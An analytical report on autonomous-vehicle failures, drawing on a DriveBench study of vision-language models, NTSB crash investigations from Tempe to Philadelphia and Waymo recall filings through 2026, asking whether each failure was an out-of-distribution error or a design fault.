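Driving systems can hallucinate in the way language models do if they use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Some developers use these models to interpret unusual scenes, as Waymo does for a burning vehicle, or to explain driving decisions. An explanation is useful for safety only if the model bases it on the road in front of the car.

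*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes DriveBench, a test of 12 vision-language models using 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images. The questions covered what was in the scene, what other road users would do and what the car should do next. The researchers asked these questions with clean images, with images degraded in various ways, and with no image.

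The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was badly degraded or missing. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models relied on general knowledge and on clues in the question. A model asked about a vehicle "in front of the car" can guess that the vehicle is going straight, because most vehicles are.

Ordinary scoring can hide this behaviour. Suppose that "straight on" is the right answer to 80% of the questions about other vehicles. A model that always gives that answer scores 80% with or without the images, so a tester might call it robust. DriveBench had such imbalances, and according to the paper, they and weak scoring methods concealed the problem. A better test would pair similar scenes in which the same question has opposite answers, so that a model has to use the image to get both right.

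A detailed answer about a missing image is a hallucination, because nothing the model received supports it. Whether it is also an OOD error is less clear. Missing images may be rare in the training data, but removing the image also changes the right answer to "I cannot tell". The model may have learned to answer every question definitely, as models do when their training gives no credit for abstaining. A test could fine-tune a model to decline some questions with missing images, then show it kinds of image damage that were absent from its training. If it declined with a missing image but described a road through a cracked lens, the unfamiliar damage would be a likely cause.

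DriveBench graded written answers that no car acted on. In a vehicle, other sensors and a separate safety check might catch an invented description before it affected the steering. The openpilot crash shows why those safeguards have to be tested in the complete system.

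## What crash investigations found

Crash investigators can often obtain the vehicle's log of what its software detected and decided, but they cannot repeat the scene with one thing changed. Several of the most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the probable cause of transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its reports usually explain well how a detection error led to a collision, but contain much less about why the software made the error, which is the subject of the four questions about out-of-distribution (OOD) errors.

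### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 45 mph, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software never labelled her a pedestrian:

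| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
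| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and the locations where the car had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier locations. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

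At an assumed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the woman moved about 6 metres across the road between the first detection and 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software identified the danger. Her positions over that time would have shown something crossing the road. But after the label changed 4.2 seconds before impact, the software had only 0.3 seconds of history for its next logged prediction. She would have moved about 40 centimetres in that time. The software combined this short history with the goal it assigned to vehicles, and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

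A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continued to detect the person and label them as a pedestrian.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.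 In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay depended on an attentive operator.

Without the delay, but with the same jerk limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Judging by the logged speeds, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and under that limit braking took 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s². The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, records that Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would still have been roughly 23 mph, so the software had to recognise the danger earlier for the car to stop in time.

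The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better than Uber's software. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

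The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, including from about 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and avoid the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision had contributed. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely watched the in-car videos that would have shown phone use.

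### How much of Tempe was unfamiliar data

A classifier might switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" because its training data included few people walking beside bicycles at night, but a weak classifier might do the same on a familiar scene. The NTSB does not describe the training data. It reports that Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and that operators occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber therefore had opportunities to record such scenes, but this doesn't establish how many it labelled and used for training.

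The NTSB's explanation of the wrong labels is also unclear. In one passage, it says the system failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, and the design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere. Failing to assign her the goal of crossing could explain why the system predicted the wrong path, but it would explain the wrong labels only if the classifier took crosswalks into account. In another passage, the NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

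The closest thing to a causal test is a replay in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version detected the woman and classified her correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported that the software predicted she would cross and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that time. If the replay is reliable, the sensors recorded enough information to avoid the crash, so a sensor limit did not cause it.

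Replaying the crash with Uber's new software doesn't separate the effects of unfamiliar data from those of bad design, because the new version contained many changes. For example, it kept an object's history when the label changed, and it no longer delayed braking. A replay of the old software with only the history rule changed would test whether that change alone would have prevented the crash. Another replay, with the bicycle removed from the sensor data and everything else left the same, would test whether the unusual combination of a person and a bicycle caused the wrong labels.

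Design choices and poor supervision almost certainly turned a labelling error into a fatal crash. If the car had kept its record of the woman's earlier positions, it might have braked for her without ever identifying her correctly. The labelling error may have been an out-of-distribution error, but the evidence does not establish this.

The changing labels were also a sign of uncertainty that the software could have used. Uber's planner, like the one in Norden and colleagues' simulated openpilot crash, did not respond cautiously enough to doubtful information. The crash is further evidence against a strong version of Cummings's claim that such models cannot assess their own estimates.

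### Williston, May 2016

A person using a driver-assistance system has to notice whatever the system misses, and the system's makers may know in advance what some of those things will be. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit the side of a semitrailer at 74 mph near Williston, Florida. The truck pulling the trailer had turned left across the car's path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the Tesla's driver died.

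The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record of the car detecting the lorry as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were enabled, but neither activated. Tesla had designed them to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify the crossing lorry and had failed to do so.

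Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking, in cars up to the 2016 model year, was designed for vehicles crossing the car's path. In NHTSA's track tests, the Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing or turning vehicles. Mobileye, which supplied the Tesla's vision technology, said after the crash that emergency braking at the time was designed for rear-end collisions. The company expected to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018.

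Tesla's own explanation at the time was that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and both explanations could be true. The NTSB also describes a fallback that let the cruise control brake for an object it could not classify if both the camera and the radar detected it. The lack of a function for crossing traffic therefore doesn't fully explain why the fallback stayed inactive. One of the sensors may have missed the trailer, or the software may have rejected its signal.

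A known limitation and an OOD error can also overlap. If engineers had trained the vision system only on images of the backs of vehicles, the side of a trailer would have been an OOD input, which could have caused the missed detection. But the side images would have been missing because nobody had specified that the car should brake for crossing vehicles. Adding them to the training data would not by itself have given the car a rule for doing so.

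There is therefore very strong evidence of a known limitation but only weak evidence of an out-of-distribution error. A missing function explains the failure at least as well as unfamiliar data does, and the NTSB's account does not describe the training set.

The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He and the lorry driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was for roads with entry and exit ramps, where crossing traffic would be unusual. This road had ordinary junctions, but he could still use Autopilot there. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing him to disengage from driving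 for long periods.

### Stationary vehicles in Culver City, San Antonio and Philadelphia

In January 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot ran into a fire engine stopped in a motorway lane in Culver City, California. The car had been following another vehicle, which changed lanes and left the fire engine directly ahead. The Tesla then accelerated towards the cruising speed its driver had set. The NTSB found that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation.

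Many driver-assistance systems have trouble with stationary vehicles of every kind, so a crash into a fire engine stopped in a motorway lane may not be due to a gap in the training data, even though the sight is unusual. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from bridges and signs, which can look like stopped vehicles. Manufacturers may therefore delay or prevent emergency braking when only the radar detects a stationary object.

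Researchers could test whether the fire engine's unusual appearance explains the crash by putting an ordinary car in its place and repeating the other vehicle's lane change. If the Tesla hit the ordinary car too, the fire engine's appearance would not be the explanation. A known limitation is a more probable explanation for Culver City than the fire engine's appearance, though it is less certain there than for Williston.

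The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two later crashes, which provide better evidence because Ford explained its design to investigators. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, at night in early 2024. In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit a Hyundai at 72 mph after the Hyundai had stopped behind a Toyota. The police report indicates that the Toyota had broken down and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died.

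Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. It defines a stationary vehicle as one the sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that the system might otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for them could affect surrounding traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

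The NTSB's account leaves little doubt that the cruise control didn't respond because of this rule, which applied to all stationary vehicles. At 75 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed down even if the Honda had been the most common car in Ford's training data, so unfamiliar data cannot explain why it didn't respond.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without the 65 mph cut-off, and its failure is harder to explain. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford recorded data for the two seconds before impact. At first its combined camera and radar system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had swerved around the stopped Hyundai. It detected the Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 49 feet away, and its confidence that the Hyundai was a real threat was too low to trigger emergency braking. Even if the Ford had immediately braked at 1 g, close to the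 limit on a dry road, it would have slowed by only about 9 mph before impact.

The camera alone did not detect a threat. Darkness, the curve in the road, the swerving car or a lack of similar images in training could explain this. Two seconds of data are too little to tell these explanations apart, and the Ford in San Antonio recorded even less.

The NTSB concluded that both situations were likely outside the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems. The agency inferred this without testing whether such systems could detect a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed. It relied partly on established testing programmes, the most demanding of which went up to only about 50 mph in tests with stopped vehicles. Ford also said it would not expect emergency braking of this generation to respond in such conditions.

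Newer cars may be able to avoid hitting stationary vehicles. A US safety standard that most vehicles must meet by September 2029 requires emergency braking to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including in the dark. From there up to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. It cites an analysis of crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

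Ford's driver-monitoring camera also had limitations. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds. The system had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash that he was looking away, but each brief glance at the road reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded that the driver was facing forward. She was probably using a phone held between her eyes and the road, and the system tracked only the direction of her gaze, so it could not tell whether she was looking at the phone or the road. The NTSB estimated that she was also well above the legal alcohol limit. The system's design explains the monitoring failures without assuming that either driver's behaviour was unlike the training data.

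### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

Failures of driver assistance do not show how a system performs without human supervision. In March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection.

According to Cruise, the car had at first detected both sections of the bus and recognised that it could bend. When the rear section then hid the front one, the car kept predicting the rear's movement from how it expected the front to move. It gave too little weight to the rear's actual movement and braked too late. In its recall filing, Cruise also described the defect as inaccurate prediction of how articulated vehicles move.

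By this account, the rear of the bus was in view of the sensors, and lidar can measure the distance to a visible surface directly. The error was therefore in prediction, and the car did not need to recognise an articulated bus to avoid hitting the surface ahead. As in Tempe, a label and its assumptions influenced the car's behaviour more than the measured positions did.

Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so the training data probably included them. A bending bus with its front section hidden may have been rare in that data, which would make it an edge case in Koopman's sense. But a poor rule for combining predictions with measurements would explain the crash equally well. A simulation could repeat the scene once with the front of the bus visible and once with a rigid bus. If the car braked in time in both, the combination probably caused the error, though Cruise would still have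 to show whether its training data contained similar scenes. This was therefore very likely a prediction error, but only possibly an OOD error.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

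The engineering firm Exponent, hired by Cruise to find the technical cause, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software therefore moved the car out of traffic, when it should have kept the car where it was, as after a frontal impact. The woman's lower legs remained visible to a side camera, and the software detected them briefly but did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

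Koopman's reconstruction, which draws on the published investigation reports, separates the initial collision from the decision to move afterwards. He argues that a robotaxi should recognise and respond to a collision happening beside it, and that after an impact it needs to know where everyone is. He also criticises the assumption that pulling over is always safe. The software had detected a pedestrian just before the impact and had no evidence that she had moved clear, so it should have treated her disappearance as a reason to stay still.

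The case for an OOD error is strongest in this crash. Recordings of a person trapped under a car must be extremely rare, and a classifier trained mostly on upright pedestrians might well fail to recognise a pair of legs beside a wheel. But the published findings do not establish that unfamiliarity caused the wrong impact classification. An inaccurate estimate of the woman's position, or a badly designed rule for deciding which side of the car had been hit, could have produced the same result.

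Engineers could test this with a crash dummy. They could vary its position and posture while keeping the force and direction of the impact the same, and record when the software reported a side impact. If errors occurred mainly in postures missing from the training data, and training on those postures removed them, the cause would probably be the software's unfamiliarity with those postures. If errors occurred at the same impact angles regardless of posture, that would suggest a fault in the rule.

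There is strong evidence that a design rule contributed to the dragging. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a side impact, which made a perception error much more harmful. If the car had stayed still after any collision with a person it could no longer locate, it would not have dragged her, even though it had misclassified the impact. An OOD error in perception is plausible, and more likely than in the Tempe crash, but unproven.

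### What the logs cannot establish

Detailed logs let investigators trace the sequence of events and rule out some explanations. In Tempe, the logs show that the car detected the woman several seconds before the crash, so its sensors did not miss her completely. But investigators often depend on the manufacturer for this evidence. The NTSB needed Tesla's proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the Williston data, and Uber ran the replay of its own crash.

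A log from one crash also cannot show how often the same error occurs. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Nothing in that record resembled the fatal crash. The software could have mislabelled many pedestrians without causing a collision, and those errors would not appear in a list of crashes.

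Uber could have estimated how common the error was by searching its recordings of the 50,000 trips along the route for people crossing away from crosswalks. It could then have counted how often the system changed its label for them and how often it predicted their path incorrectly. This search would include people who crossed safely, whom a crash investigation leaves out.

The crashes are difficult to count. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported to NHTSA 35 crashes involving its driver assistance, three of them fatal. The NTSB found that manufacturers learn of such crashes in different ways and sometimes late, and concluded that NHTSA's data is probably incomplete. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate without the distance driven with the system switched on.

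None of these NTSB reports describes the perception models' training data, which is a more basic obstacle to identifying OOD errors. An investigator could ask a developer to search its training set for scenes that share specific features with the crash, such as a person pushing a bicycle, darkness and the lack of a crosswalk. If the search found thousands of close matches, unfamiliarity would be an unlikely explanation. If it found none, the investigator would still need a replay with the unusual feature removed to find out whether that feature had caused the error.

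## Recalls and defect investigations of robotaxi fleets

The NTSB's reports describe a few crashes in detail. Recall filings are much shorter, but each covers a whole fleet and may list many incidents that the company has traced to the same defect. Cruise recalled its software over the bus and dragging crashes, and Waymo later submitted at least eight recall filings to NHTSA between February 2024 and November 2026.

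### What a recall filing contains

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or software must notify NHTSA in a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. The company gives the number of vehicles, describes the defect, the risk and the remedy, and explains how it learned of the problem. It must also report on progress later. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo about one recall, NHTSA asks for eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones.

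A software recall need not take a robotaxi off the road, because Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself. It had already updated every car before it submitted the first four of these six filings, so their main value is as a public record:

| Failure | Filed | Vehicles | Incidents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a towed pickup | February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions |
| Hitting a utility pole | June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision |
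| Hitting chains and gates | May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 police citations |
| Entering flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 entry |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries |

The vehicle counts include every car with the affected system, whether or not it failed. In every filing, Waymo estimates that 100% of these cars have the defect. Unlike human drivers, cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

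A company has to describe a defect in general terms in its filing, which groups related incidents together. Sixteen collisions with chains and gates look like a weakness in the system, even if any one of them would look like a freak event. Filings also include failures that a list of crashes would leave out, such as the school-bus violations in the table, none of which caused a collision.

The filings contain much less about why the software failed. All six have a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left blank or marked "not reported". Some information about causes appears elsewhere in the reports, but none of them describes the training data or gives the number of similar situations that the cars handled correctly, so none of these failures can count as a well-supported out-of-distribution (OOD) error.

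NHTSA can also investigate before a company decides on a recall. Its Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, as it did after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, which concerns its intended behaviour as much as its perception. After a recall, the agency can open a recall query to find out whether the company's remedy worked.

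### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the company's software may have wrongly predicted how vehicles towed this way would move. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) attributed the wrong prediction to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the tow truck and the pickup.

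This is the best candidate for an OOD error in the series. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, and a model trained on ordinary traffic might predict that a vehicle will move in the direction its wheels point. But a hand-written rule based on the same assumption would fail in the same way. The second collision makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but either unfamiliar data or a bad rule would produce the same error again. A simulation could straighten the pickup behind the tow truck without changing its position or speed. If the prediction became correct, the angle caused the error, and a search of the training data could then show whether such angles were missing.

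In May 2024, a Waymo car hit an ordinary utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision. The pole stood within the road, with no hard road edge on the map to keep the car away from it. The perception system gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole was also in the car's intended path, and no other object nearby would have made the car steer away.

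The car had therefore detected something but given it the wrong damage score. Poles are common, but poles inside the drivable area may have been rare in the training data. On most streets the map would have kept the car away from a pole even if the score was wrong, so the map could hide a weakness in the scoring. Waymo updated both the software and the map, so a lack of further collisions would not show which change had prevented them.

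Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions with chains and gates to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded", without saying which. A thin chain may also return too little laser light for lidar to detect it reliably, which would be a sensor limit. The 16 collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA had found seven of them when it questioned Waymo in May 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. The company says it had already identified the problem and that its November 2024 software made such collisions much less likely, but it gives no figures.

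### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation the next month in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

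In many of these cases, the cars' software had identified the need to stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

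A conflict between two design rules explains this failure at least as well as unfamiliar data does. Staying stopped for a school bus and not blocking one are both sensible aims, but when they conflicted, the software prioritized not blocking the bus. Waymo's remedy reversed that priority.

An OOD error inside the system is still possible. If a learned model decides when the car is blocking another vehicle, the new predictions may have been unlike those in its training data, even though nothing on the street had changed. Waymo does not say whether that component is learned or written by hand.

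The timing alone is weak evidence that the August release caused the failures. Most cars received it in mid-September, soon after the school year began, when any weakness around school buses would have become more visible anyway. Waymo's engineers traced the mechanism in October, which is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check their analysis.

### Testing the school-bus remedy

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district counted its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025) reports that the district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for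 nearly a minute before the car passed. Waymo had refused the district's request to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses.

In its recall filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least eight of Austin's 20 citations therefore had another cause or had not yet been linked to the defect.

An incident in January 2026 involved the same violation but a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed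 it during the same stop.

The car was right to stop and request help, so an unfamiliar scene is a poor explanation for the violation. The direct cause was a person's wrong answer, combined with a design that let the car proceed on a single answer. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its inquiry into this and similar incidents in Austin was still open in September 2026.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says in its summary that most of the incidents it identified happened after the remedy was complete on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The query was still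 open in early December.

The violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars illegally passed 40 buses in the two months before the fix and 60 in the following year. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 5. A fair comparison would also allow for changes in the size of the fleet and for school holidays.

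Waymo's reply is also incomplete evidence. A citation depends on a camera or an officer recording the violation, and schools close for much of the summer. Even a perfect record would set only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the cars meet n stopped buses without a violation, the highest failure rate p consistent with this at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A fleet could meet 1,000 stopped school buses without a violation and still have a true violation rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses a month would illegally pass about 30 of them. NHTSA would therefore need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met before and after the fix, as well as the cause of each failure.

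### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*, but nobody was hurt.

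Waymo defines the defect as a failure to stop on higher-speed roads after detecting such water, so a failure of detection alone does not explain the accident. As in the simulated openpilot crash, the system had a useful warning but responded too weakly. Waymo does not explain why the failure affected faster roads, but its engineers may have wanted to avoid sudden stops in fast traffic, as Ford did when it designed its cruise control not to brake for stationary vehicles at high speeds.

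Unfamiliar data could still have contributed. The word "potentially" in Waymo's description suggests that the software lacked a confident estimate of the water's depth, perhaps because its training data contained few floods. But depth is hard to judge from the surface of muddy water, so more training images might not have helped. The car may also have detected the water too late to stop. By the stopping-distance formula used in the stop-sign experiments, a car at 40 mph needs about 84 metres to stop on wet asphalt, and Waymo does not say how far away the water was when the car detected it.

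A simulation could separate these explanations by giving the planner input that shows, with full certainty, deep water 200 metres ahead. If the car still drove into the water, the failure could be explained without unfamiliar images or late detection.

Waymo restricted its service on the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA asked for an amended report that described one. Despite these restrictions, Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets, so it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

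### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that closed them. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, and that the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

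A failure to recognise a closed ramp could be an OOD error. Waymo had opened its freeway service in California only in November 2025, so it may have had far fewer recordings of freeway closures than of city roadworks. Prioritising the wrong hazard is a planning error, which could occur even if the car recognised every cone. Because of the "and/or", outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven Bay Area cases each explanation applies to.

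In an amended report of 2 July, Waymo describes a remedy for both. The new software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also made more remote assistance available in these zones. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the Burlingame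 incident had occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). Waymo then suspended its freeway service in every other market.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury.

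The same kind of failure occurred in Phoenix and the Bay Area in spring and again near Burlingame in autumn, which makes it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It is still unclear whether the June remedy reduced the failure rate, because Waymo expanded its California service area in August and nobody has published how many closures its cars passed correctly before or after the remedy.

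The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break rather than a missed closure sign. In a traffic break, a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that he had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but naturally slowed down and stayed behind the police car the first time he encountered one. He treats Waymo's failure as a failure to interpret a novel situation. This is plausible, since traffic breaks are probably rare in driving data, but the car may instead have followed a rule for passing slow vehicles that made no exception for the police. Replacing the police car in a simulation with an ordinary car that weaves in the same way would show whether the software treated the police car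 differently.

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), it follows a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. AutoSpies adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop, and that the car drove on once crossing traffic hid the officer and the junction seemed clear. If so, the car recognised the signal but stopped acting on it, so recognising more hand signals would not prevent such a collision. The software has to retain an instruction after the officer disappears from view, just as Uber's software should have retained a pedestrian's earlier positions when its label for her changed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

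### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

A power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars could handle a dark signal, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do. With so many signals dark, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

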